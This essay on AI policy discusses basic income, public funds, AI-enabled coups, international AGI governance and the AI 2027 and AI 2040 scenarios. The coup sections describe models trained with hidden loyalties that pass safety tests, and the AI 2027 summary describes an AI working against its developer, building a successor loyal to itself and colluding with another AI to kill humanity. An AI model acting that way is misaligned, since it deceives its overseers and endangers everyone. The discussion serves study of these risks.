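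Cash payments have been tested the most. In a trial by the research group OpenResearch, which Altman helped to fund, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that those who got the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others. In a smaller German trial, people who received €1,200 a month worked about as much as people who got nothing.

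Much of the argument about trials that give people free money is over whether it makes them lazy. That matters a lot today, because lost work reduces economic output, but it would hardly matter if nobody needed the work. The trials can't show what would happen if people had to rely on the money for life, or if everyone received it, in which case landlords might raise rents.

A basic income of $20,000 a year for each of 340 million Americans would cost $6.8 trillion, more than a fifth of what the country produces. If AI tripled output, the same payment would take about 7%. A basic income that is unaffordable now could become cheap, provided the government can tax the growth.

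### Owning shares instead of receiving benefits

Some people would rather give everyone capital than cash, because owners don't have to ask for their income each year. The United States has begun to do this in a small way with a 2025 law that gives $1,000 in an investment account to each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 7% return, that grows to about $3,400 by age 18. But a person would need $500,000 to live on $20,000 a year from a 4% return.

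People can also sell what they own. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, often because they needed the money, and a small number of insiders came to control much of the country's industry. Someone who has just lost their job to AI would be under similar pressure to sell, so accounts would protect people better if holders could spend the income from their shares but not sell them.

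A public fund avoids this problem because nobody can sell their share. The oldest well-known example is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state set up in 1976 to invest some of its oil revenue. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found that the dividend had no effect on total employment, though it increased part-time work by 1.8 percentage points.

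Alaska's Permanent Fund holds more than $100,000 per resident, but its dividend is far too small to live on, partly because the state uses much of the fund's income for its own budget. Alaskans defended the dividend in 1999, when 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But in 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor cut the dividend by about half without their consent. Collective ownership gave Alaskans a popular and visible claim, but their income from the fund still depended on politicians. That dependence would be more worrying if people had lost the political leverage that comes from work.

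Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds about $2 trillion, or over $350,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend no more than about 3% of it a year, roughly $10,000 per person, and spends the money on public services. An American fund that paid everyone $20,000 a year from a 4% return would need $170 trillion, about as much as all American households own today. No government could buy that much at current prices, so a fund would have to start early, while AI shares are still relatively cheap, or receive shares as a tax.

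OpenAI proposed a fund of this kind in April 2026, in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings, including people who own no shares. The company also suggested relying more on taxes on capital and less on taxes on wages, expanding benefits automatically when job losses pass a set level, and trying a four-day week. These ideas would still help if wages collapsed, except the shorter week, which helps only people with jobs. But OpenAI left governments and AI companies to work out how to pay for the fund, and the amount people receive would depend largely on that. If the fund received a 5% stake in AI companies worth a combined $10 trillion and earned 4% a year on it, each American would get about $59 a year.

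Anthropic published a set of policy options in October 2025, including retraining grants for mild disruption and national wealth funds or taxes on AI for severe disruption. In January 2026, Amodei called for progressive taxes, either general or aimed at AI companies. He warned other rich people that if they didn't support a well-designed tax, they would get a badly designed one. He and his co-founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Such promises are welcome, but they don't give the people who depend on them a right to the money or a say in where it goes.

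A public fund with large holdings in AI companies would give voters a reason to want those companies to be profitable. That could make it harder to pass safety rules that reduce profits. Spreading the fund across the whole stock market would weaken this incentive and still capture much of the gain, because other companies would profit from using AI. *AI 2040*, which describes a citizen's dividend, and *Manna*, which describes equal shares, both assume that people have already settled such questions.

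### Countries without AI companies

National taxes and funds do little for people in other countries. Poor countries have usually grown richer by selling cheap labour. Bangladesh, for example, does this by making clothes, which are over 80% of its exports. In an interview with Forethought, Trammell discusses the possibility that automation will end this kind of catch-up growth. If robots in Ohio can sew a shirt for less than a worker in Dhaka, investors have little reason to build a factory there. Bangladesh also has no large AI company to tax.

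In Amodei's dream scenario, poor countries grow by 20% a year. This could happen if AI becomes cheap enough for a country like Bangladesh to use it to run its own farms, clinics and factories, and free open models would help. But a country that has to import both its AI and its robots also has to pay for them. If nobody abroad wants its labour, it would have to rely on land, minerals, tourism or foreign aid. A fund that pays dividends only to Americans would leave out about 96% of the world's population.

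## Preventing a small group from taking power through AI

A government that no longer needs its people might gradually stop supporting them without anyone planning it, but a few people could also use AI to take over the state deliberately. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this could happen even in an established democracy, and that a single person might be able to do it.

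### Why seizing power has taken many people

In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army, police and KGB tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They formally commanded nearly every armed man in the country, but the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Subordinates refuse orders partly out of conscience and partly because they can go to prison for carrying them out. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, quoted in Lawfare, calls this threat "a very powerful check" on the American executive branch. Nobody can imprison an AI system, and unless its developers or the law require otherwise, it will do what its operators trained it to do.

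Subordinates can also expose illegal plans. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) point out in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. This check is stronger when more people know about a plan. If 100 officials know and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If 100 copies of one AI system replace them, each with the same 5% chance, the copies will probably all report the plan or all stay silent, so the chance of a report remains about 5%.

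### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

In the most open of the three routes that Davidson and colleagues describe, a head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to that one leader. *Law-Following AI* (2025), an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls such systems "AI henchmen" if they break the law whenever this helps the person they serve. It describes a hypothetical president in 2032 who is losing an election and secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the opposing candidate. The agents take control of the candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, without any soldier having to agree to the murder or even know about it.

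People who hold no public office could take power through AI models with hidden loyalties. Someone senior at an AI company could train a model to secretly serve them. The model would pass its safety tests, the army would buy it, and it would behave normally until that person wanted to use it. If AI systems build their successors, each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, long after the people who might have noticed it had stopped reading the code.

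A small group could also gain exclusive access to the strongest systems. Executives or officials who had a much better AI than anyone else, even for a few months, could use it to plan strategy, break into computers, design weapons and sway public opinion. Amodei calls an AI used for strategy in this way a "virtual Bismarck".

| Route | Main safeguards proposed | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
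| AI openly loyal to one leader | Train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup | The leader changes the rules, or stays within the law |
| Hidden loyalties | Audit models and their training, and buy military AI from several suppliers | Auditors miss the loyalty, or a small part of the army is enough |
| Exclusive access | Record and limit use inside the company, and give several institutions access | Wider access also spreads dangerous abilities |

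Buying AI from several suppliers limits the damage from a hidden loyalty that auditors miss. If five companies each supply a fifth of an army's AI, one corrupt developer controls at most a fifth of it. That could still be enough to seize power, because coups have often succeeded with a few units while the rest of the army waited to see who would win.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude forbids the model from helping any person or group seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The company gives the same reason as Davidson and colleagues: power grabs have always needed many people to cooperate, and AI could replace those people. But the constitution covers the models that Anthropic offers to the general public, and it allows for specialised models that don't fully fit it, which are the kind an army would be most likely to want. Amodei has also suggested that AI companies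 publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without oversight, and not to use their products as propaganda.

AI that can refuse an order needs values that its user can't override, and some people think this is dangerous in itself. An AI with no aims beyond following instructions seems less likely to try to take power for itself. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that this is "a great argument" but that he isn't sure it works. Models may pick up goals from their training text even if nobody intends it. A model trained to obey any order might also take on the character of a person who would obey any order. He also observes that a handful of people at a few companies now decide these systems' character.

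A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that plotters would have to trust their AI completely, because they couldn't easily use other people to check on it. If the AI turned out to have its own aims, the plotters would already have given it the means to pursue them. Preventing coups by humans therefore also makes a takeover by AI somewhat less likely.

### An elected leader who breaks no law

These safeguards work best against obvious crimes. Suppose a president wins an election after promising to shrink the bureaucracy. She requires every agency to replace most of its staff with AI systems trained on her speeches, orders and past decisions. The systems follow every statute and court ruling. She now directs work that used to require millions of people, though nobody has staged a coup.

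American law might well allow a president to use AI to control the executive branch. Rozenshtein (2025) points out in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that the Supreme Court increasingly reads the constitution as giving the president control of the whole branch. In practice, though, no president could supervise its nearly three million employees. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from the Oval Office and find that nothing happened. An AI that had learned the president's preferences could apply them even to decisions the president had never heard of, such as whether to grant a wetlands permit.

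The US government already uses AI for some of its work. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency used one of Meta's open models to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, the executive branch listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, about half in operation or on trial. This count doesn't distinguish a tool that summarises documents from one that decides whom to investigate.

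A law-following AI would refuse to steer the bus off the bridge, but it would help this president. Cullen O'Keefe, who works at the Institute for Law & AI and helped develop the idea of law-following AI, accepts that it can't close every loophole. His main example is a system that combines data the government already holds or can buy, such as mortgage applications and security camera footage, and searches it for crimes. Suppose it finds that 2% of adults have committed an offence that prosecutors could prove. At that rate, 10,000 opposition organisers would include 200 offenders. The government could prosecute all 200 and hardly anyone else. They would all be guilty, and American courts rarely accept selective prosecution as a defence.

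The president's lawyers could widen the loopholes. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel tells the rest of the executive branch what is lawful. If government AI has to accept its opinions, the safeguard depends on a few lawyers whom the president appoints.

The president has a point, since people voted for her programme and officials who quietly delay lawful policies are frustrating an election result. Software might also treat citizens more consistently than tired officials do. Rozenshtein accepts that AI could make government faster and less biased, but he thinks that friction from independent officials protects people from tyranny. Both points seem right, because refusing illegal orders is very different from obstructing lawful ones. AI could in principle remove the obstruction while still refusing illegal orders.

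It matters more whether voters can still remove the president. Her successor could retrain the government's AI systems within days, so her policies would be easy to reverse. But each president would control far more than any president does now, so incumbents would have more to lose in an election and a stronger motive to interfere with the vote. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could comply automatically with court orders and report abuses to Congress. Features like these would help keep elections and courts effective even if the officials who now do this work were gone.

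### Legislative consent

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that Congress ban AI by default in the government functions most open to abuse. The candidates are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. To use AI in one of these, the president would have to submit a description of the system, its safeguards, its permitted users and its test results, and Congress would have to pass a law approving it. Narrow AI tools and testing would be exempt. Officials who deliberately broke the ban could face criminal charges.

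The proposal for legislators to review AI systems is modeled on the Senate's power to confirm the heads of departments. Senators can't sensibly interview every clerk, so they concentrate on the top officials. O'Keefe argues that if one AI system does the work of a whole department, its design matters at least as much as the choice of the department's head. Legislators could judge the character of a particular system much as they judge a nominee's, even if they could never write a law that defined good character.

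Under this scheme, the president in the example could automate the Department of Agriculture without asking anyone, but would have to ask before automating the FBI. That distinction seems sensible, although it could miss some dangerous functions. For example, tax officials can harass an opponent with civil audits, which are not criminal investigations.

Congress can stop a president from using these AI systems much more easily if the law already bans her from doing so. Without a ban, Congress has to pass a law, which the president can veto, so opponents need two-thirds of both houses. A ban would require her to win a majority in both houses, so either house could stop her by doing nothing. But a president could also veto the ban itself, so the best time to pass one is probably before any president has come to rely on these systems, or when a president expects to hand them to a rival. Even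 with a ban, a Congress controlled by the president's own party might approve whatever she asked for.

O'Keefe concedes that Congress is gridlocked and unpopular, but he wants it to have its own AI research office, with separate staff for the majority and the minority. Without one, legislators would depend on the executive branch for information about its own AI.

A company can also refuse to supply its AI for some purposes. In March a federal judge temporarily blocked the Defense Department from treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The dispute set off a wider argument about autonomous weapons and contracts that permit "any lawful use". A company's refusal is a much weaker safeguard than a law, because a government can often buy from another company or download an open model.

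### Who should hold the strongest AI

Rules for one government leave open which organisations should control the most capable AI systems, a question that would matter enormously if progress were fast. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The paper calls this speculative, but even a small chance of it is a reason to care who runs that project.

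The table compares five arrangements. In the last, Bostrom's Open Global Investment, companies build the AI, and people and governments worldwide can buy shares in those companies.

| Arrangement | Who could abuse it | Who could stop them | If one member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival private companies under law | Company leaders, or a government that takes a company over | The government, and rivals with similar AI | The others carry on |
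| A lead for democracies, secured by chip controls | The leading governments, above all the American one | Their own courts, legislatures and voters | A country that supplies chip-making equipment could end the lead |
| A coalition of democracies | The United States, with 52% of the votes | Other founders, who hold kill switches and parts of the model | An American exit could leave the rest with little |
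| A wider consortium without a majority holder | A bloc of members, or the managers | The remaining members | The member may build a rival system |
| Open Global Investment | Executives, or the host government | Regulators, courts and shareholders | An investor can sell, but a host country could seize the company |

*Rival companies* have the advantage that a government can take over one that is becoming too powerful. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that nothing similar restrains a government's own AI project. However, the same power lets a government take the AI for itself. Competitors also restrain each other only while they are closely matched, which is when they have the most reason to rush.

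### The argument for a democratic lead

Amodei thinks governments are more likely than companies to misuse AI to seize power. He is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and extensive surveillance. He ranks democracies that are strong in AI second, followed by undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own.

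He considers whether existing defences would be enough. Nuclear weapons might not deter a country with millions of AI geniuses, because the AIs might find ways to locate submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. A takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never present a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response. Drones and cyberdefence could counter an AI-equipped attacker, but only if the defender's AI were about as good as the attacker's. Recursive self-improvement might let the leader in AI pull further ahead.

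Even a balance between several powers would not satisfy him, because each could be safe from the others and still oppress its own people, like the three rival empires in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He therefore wants democracies to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, arm themselves with AI, and lead by enough to contain autocracies.

He would let democracies use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", which rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He doubts that existing law is adequate, because the American constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation on every street corner, and AI could make it possible to listen to them all. He finds autonomous weapons a harder case. Ukraine needs drones, but he fears an army with too few "fingers on the button" and suggests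 oversight from outside the executive branch.

The plan is more specific about gaining a lead than about restraining the country that has it. Amodei compares democracies' AI to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. If the leading democracy became autocratic after the controls had worked, there might be no foreign power that could resist it. The argument is strongest if democratic institutions hold up under pressure. O'Keefe and colleagues give reasons to worry about whether they will in the United States, including mass firings of inspectors general and prosecutions of political opponents on dubious legal theories.

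Chip controls also need several countries to cooperate. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands alone could undo much of the policy. That gives American allies some influence over how the United States uses its lead, though only until it no longer needs new chips from them.

### Sharing control between countries

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would turn that influence into votes. It proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban large training runs outside the project and pay one or more companies to develop AGI inside it. Countries that agreed not to compete would receive access to the AI, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use it to violate their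 sovereignty. The founders have only about 9% of the world's population, which the paper acknowledges is unjust.

The United States would own 52% and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The second condition matters because the United States could end up with two-thirds of the votes by itself. Companies may buy some of the 23% of shares set aside for later investors, but those shares carry no votes. If companies bought all 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. The only remaining check would be the need for five other founders to agree, and the draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves that condition out.

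To stop the United States from taking over, half the data centres would be abroad, leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model. These safeguards are ingenious but have drawbacks. A kill switch that any founder can use lets each of them blackmail the rest. A model also has to be decrypted before it can run, so a country that hosts half the data centres might find a way to copy it. The draft treaty has no procedure for withdrawal either.

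The proposal follows the example of Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions also needed support from allies with another 12.5%. In return for a quick deal on good terms, the United States promised to renegotiate later. It kept the promise, and from 1973 a new agreement capped its share of the votes at 40%. Intelsat's network covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

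This shows that a dominant country will sometimes share control of a valuable technology and later give up its majority. But no country could use satellites to disarm the others. The AGI treaty would postpone agreement on its permanent terms until as late as five years after AGI arrives. If the first project could quickly overpower everyone else, the United States would by then have no need to negotiate, and the temporary terms would become permanent. It would be safer to settle the permanent terms before AGI arrives.

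A wider consortium, with no American majority even at the start, would reduce this danger but would be harder to set up and hold together. Intelsat's members began competing with it through domestic satellites in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. Wealthy countries eventually lost interest, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Although these rival satellite networks did little harm, a rival AGI project started by members would restart the race that the consortium was meant to prevent.

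*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under rules set by their government, with stronger corporate governance, protection from expropriation and shareholders from many countries. This would avoid creating a new international body. Bostrom's main argument is that courts and investors have tested property rights for a long time, while nobody has tested a treaty for sharing superintelligence. This difference matters a lot if AGI is only a few years away.

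Shares are better at spreading money than control, though. A teacher in Kenya with ten shares would benefit if the company did well, but she couldn't stop its chief executive from training a secretly loyal model, or the host government from seizing the data centres. Foreign governments with large stakes would have a stronger reason to object to a seizure, and perhaps the means to retaliate. Wide share ownership therefore makes a takeover riskier, but preventing one still depends on the host country's courts and regulators.

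### Concentration against dispersion

If only one project develops advanced AI, it can pause without fear that a rival will overtake it. It also has fewer sites to secure against theft and can forbid dangerous uses everywhere at once. But whoever controls the project may control everyone. With many projects, nobody can easily dominate, but each has a reason to neglect safety, and there are more systems that a terrorist could misuse or a careless engineer could mishandle.

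Spreading AI development across more projects can raise or lower the risk of tyranny, because each project adds someone who could attempt a takeover, but rivals may make each attempt less likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head of any AI project has a 5% chance of trying, and that with only one project an attempt succeeds 80% of the time. The risk is then 4%. With five projects, the total risk falls to about 2.5% if rivals cut the chance of success to 10%, but rises to about 7% if they cut it only to 30%. More projects also make accidents more likely. If each has a 2% chance of a catastrophic accident, the chance of at least one among five is nearly 10%, before counting any added risk from racing.

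People who expect alignment to be hard and progress to be sudden will tend to prefer concentration, while those who trust engineers more than politicians will prefer dispersion. Forethought tentatively favours the coalition but worries, among other things, that well-regulated private companies might concentrate power less. If a coalition that included every important chip supplier went wrong, there would also be fewer outsiders able to threaten it.

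Some measures help whether one project or several companies develop advanced AI, so they don't have to wait for a decision on how many projects there should be. A single project can divide the authority to use its AI among several institutions, and several companies can accept the same audits of their AI for hidden loyalties.

The number of AI projects may also change without anyone choosing it. If AI self-improvement turned the leading company's head start of a few months into an unbeatable lead, that company would become a monopoly, with no voting rules, kill switches or foreign shareholders to restrain it. Governments that prefer competition would need to decide beforehand what to do if one company's lead started to grow.

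## Two scenarios that trace the whole path: AI 2027 and AI 2040

Most proposals about pace, income and power deal with one problem at a time. Someone who writes a dated scenario has to make these proposals work together, in order, in the same world. A citizen's dividend has to start before most people lose their wages, and a treaty on computer chips has to come into force before one country is too far ahead to want it. A writer who describes only the end state, as Banks did in the Culture novels, can leave out how the steps fit together.

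Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, calls this kind of test "scenario scrutiny". He told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI turn out to be unworkable once someone thinks through how governments would carry them out. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, his own group says it often wrote up an idea it liked, found that the idea contradicted another part of the scenario, and had to drop one of the two.

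Writing a scenario can expose a contradiction, but a consistent story can still be very unlikely, and every added detail makes it less probable. Some institutions therefore write several. For the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, officials combined six major uncertainties into five futures. They left out any new British policy so that they could test policies against each future. The AI Futures Project follows a single path in much more detail, which makes it easier for readers to find the step they don't believe.

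### AI 2027 and its record

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a forecast in which Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote what they thought was most likely to happen next at each point. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research, and China steals one of its models and tries to catch up. By September 2027, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, does most of the research, and the safety team finds signs that the system is working against the company.

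The story then splits when a committee of company leaders and government officials decides whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the committee votes six to four to continue because China is only months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. The American and Chinese AIs secretly cooperate, and in 2030 they kill humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes six to four to stop and investigate. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds replacements whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a handful of people control superintelligence.

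Many of AI 2027's forecasts for the period up to December 2026 have held up. It forecast that AI agents would take over much of programming in early 2026, and they did. It also forecast that the length of tasks AI can complete would grow faster than exponentially, and METR's estimate of the doubling time has fallen from about seven months in March 2025 to about 3.6 months now. In the scenario, AI has doubled the pace of OpenBrain's research by the end of 2026, which is close to METR's tentative finding at Anthropic in October. Kokotajlo says AI companies' revenue has grown even faster than he forecast. The scenario's junior programmers struggle to find work in late 2026, and payroll data on young workers are at least consistent with that.

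The political forecasts look weaker. In the scenario, China starts merging its leading AI companies into one national project in mid-2026, but the real companies still compete with each other. The most important forecasts, that AI will take over AI research entirely and then become superintelligent, are for 2027, so nobody can score them yet. Kokotajlo now expects this to take somewhat longer. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his median estimate for fully automating AI research is the end of 2028.

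### The stages of Plan A

Critics complained that *AI 2027* offered no practical way to avoid its bad ending. The AI Futures Project responded in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", which is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In its scenario, the American government does what the group thinks it should, while other governments follow their own interests. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it otherwise would have.

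The story starts in the present. Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, and AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election. The candidates argue over five options, from fastest to slowest: racing to superintelligence, using America's lead for a few months of safety work, sabotaging China to gain more time, making a deal with China, or shutting development down. In 2029 the new president chooses the deal, which is Plan A.

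Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the scenario, describes the deal in *Introducing Plan A*. Neither country trusts the other, so each has to be able to check that the other is complying. New chips are fairly easy to control because few companies design them and few factories can make them. The two governments order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and each sends inspectors. Most existing chips are in data centres that are too big to hide, and inspectors can trace others through sales records. This would locate an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries then move their chips to licensed data centres that the other can inspect. Companies have to publish how they train their models, but not the trained models themselves, and customers' conversations stay private.

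In the early 2030s, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep improving their models up to a capability limit, which the US and Chinese governments raise in step. The improvements stop in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts. Developers keep these systems in secure, closely monitored data centres. Millions or billions of copies work on alignment, medicine and most other things, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs.

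Americans live on a dividend instead. It starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for steep falls in prices. The podcast Buying Into the Singularity, which interviewed two of the authors, puts the dividend at $1 million a year, rising to $10 million by 2040.

The dividend seems to grow faster than the rest of the scenario allows. It rises 64-fold in two years, but 80,000 Hours reports that the scenario's countries limit growth to one doubling a year, which would make the economy only four times as large. Alexander says the dividend is tied to computing power, but the group's figures show computing power growing roughly 6 to 20 times over the same period. So either Americans receive a rapidly growing share of all income, or much of the increase comes from the adjustment for prices. The plan doesn't need such a large dividend, though, since a fiftieth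 of $1.6 million would still be $32,000 each.

Fast growth could also start a new arms race. Alexander points out that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America's would be nine times as large as China's after ten years. This is correct if they start out equal, because 150% growth multiplies an economy by 2.5 each year and 100% growth doubles it, so the ratio after ten years is (2.5/2)¹⁰, or about 9.3. By then the American economy would be about 9,500 times its original size, far beyond anything in the scenario. The limit on growth is meant to prevent a gap like this. Countries enforce it with tradable permits, and confine AI-run industry to special zones that all of them monitor.

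Around 2040, once researchers are confident they have solved alignment, governments give AI the final say over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", which includes nuclear weapons. Human leaders continue to make policy. If one of them attempts a coup or orders a nuclear attack for no reason, the AI refuses. Superintelligence follows soon after, though Alexander would be happy to wait until 2100 if the AIs said they needed that long to make it safe.

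### Why the plan does not go more slowly

A ten-year delay is much longer than any delay Amodei's proposed speed limit would cause, but the authors think a far longer one would also be dangerous.

They expect the treaty to decay. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran about two years after it took effect.

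The authors calculate that a secret Chinese project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors had missed would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, the rapid self-improvement that the deal forbids. Ordinary devices are less of a concern. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, another of Alexander's posts, gives the group's estimate that training one leading model on them would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, which is more than any government could secretly enlist.

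But hardware and training methods keep improving. Eventually a computer of the size a university might own could train a dangerous model, and inspectors would have little chance of finding every machine that size.

These are good reasons to use the time well, and they also weaken the plan's fallback of extending the halt if alignment is still unsolved. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. If the odds were the same for the following decade, its chance of lasting twenty years intact would be only about 27%.

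### Whether the governments would agree

The happy ending depends on five assumptions: that the American government acts wisely, that China consents, that inspection works, that about a decade is enough to solve alignment, and that people can safely hand some powers of the state to AI.

AI 2040 assumes that the American government would act wisely and doesn't try to show it. Friedman objects that nobody can stress-test a policy by assuming the political change it requires. That is fair, but the scenario can still test what would follow if the change happened. In the story, AI forecasters that have earned the public's trust help voters and politicians see what each policy would lead to. But the president has to choose the deal in 2029, before most of that help exists.

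The list of options also leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why no candidate proposes this. The government has legal powers that might allow it, and the idea could be very popular if voters were angry enough at the companies.

Richard Ngo, a researcher whom the group paid to criticise drafts, thinks the scenario gives too much weight to the race with China and too little to American politics. Kokotajlo now partly agrees. He told Lawfare that he may regret having nothing important happen before the deal, because China is more likely to sign if the United States already has a good version of the rules at home. He also thinks slowing the United States would slow China, since Chinese companies rely heavily on American advances.

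Alexander plausibly argues that China has reason to agree because it is losing the race and a tie would be an improvement. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, calls the politics "deeply naive". In his reading, the plan assumes China will like it because it fixes everything, and it leaves out what happens to Taiwan.

The terms would be hard to settle even if both governments wanted a deal. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power by 2040 and China has 20%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes one commentator who thinks China would accept equality but never a treaty that made American superiority official. Tom Davidson of Forethought worries instead that the plan gives China too much. China is well behind today, and the deal would let it nearly catch up in computing power and learn every published training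 method. Mowshowitz replies that many treaties looked impossible until the pressure became great enough. That is true, but many other treaties that looked impossible were never signed.

The authors themselves think Plan A is unlikely to happen. Friedman reports that at release they individually gave it a 3% to 15% chance. By the end of July, 80,000 Hours was reporting 5% to 20% for "Plan A (or something like it)". The looser wording may explain part of the increase. Kokotajlo also told Lawfare in August that he found the AI employees' open letter about pacing very encouraging. Even if the world adopts Plan A, he thinks there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

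### Inspection and the power of the state

Inspection has the best independent support of the five assumptions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, finds that with serious effort, countries could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. They would have to install special-purpose hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust, where computers could check sensitive records without revealing them. Some other AI activities would be harder to verify. Kokotajlo estimates that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add at most 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

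Inspectors would also have to catch a government that had prepared to cheat. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China, if it started a year before the deal, could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The group sees an 80% chance that the true figure falls within this range, and says its members' intuitions differ on the question.

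Krier is mainly concerned about the government rather than cheats. He thinks officials who can monitor data centres, restrict lines of research and limit computing power could use those powers for repression, and that the authors barely consider this risk. The authors reply that an American president can already block a company's exports or commandeer its products, and that publishing everything would let outsiders see whether officials treated a company unfairly.

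Publication would help a great deal in a country with a free press and independent courts, but much less in China, where people who noticed an abuse could do little about it. One author concedes in the comments that Plan A involves governments more than the present system, and that this is "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects them to misuse that role. In its formal reply, the group accuses Krier of misrepresentation, but as several commenters point out, much of what the reply lists is ordinary disagreement.

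Another critique, titled *AI 2040*, argues that the deal only creates transparency and leaves the important decisions to whoever has the most bargaining power. In reply, an author accepts that the agreement has little structure and that countries would have to muddle through case by case, but he still thinks they would do much better if they could see each other's research.

### What happens if the deal collapses

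Davidson's main objection, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, is that if the plan failed, the outcome could be worse than if nobody had tried it. The deal holds back software but lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood. If the deal broke down, companies could immediately use all the new chips for AI self-improvement.

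How much faster that would be depends on how much AI research relies on computing power. Davidson, citing the authors, assumes that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast. Kokotajlo guessed on Lawfare that it would be three times as fast. The table shows how long an explosion would take, assuming it would have taken a year with the chips of 2030.

| When the deal collapses | Computing power compared with 2030 | Five times faster per tenfold increase | Three times faster per tenfold increase |
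|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

The shortest times are probably too short. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* notes that if an experiment takes a week to produce a result, more chips won't produce it sooner. But governments would struggle to respond even within 41 days.

Plan A's remedy for this problem is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centres in places like Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China builds its own in places like Canada. The chips also stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them an encrypted message. If the deal fails, each side destroys the other's new chips, leaving both with roughly what they had before the deal. Kokotajlo describes this as a fail-safe, and says Plan A could go ahead without it at greater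 risk.

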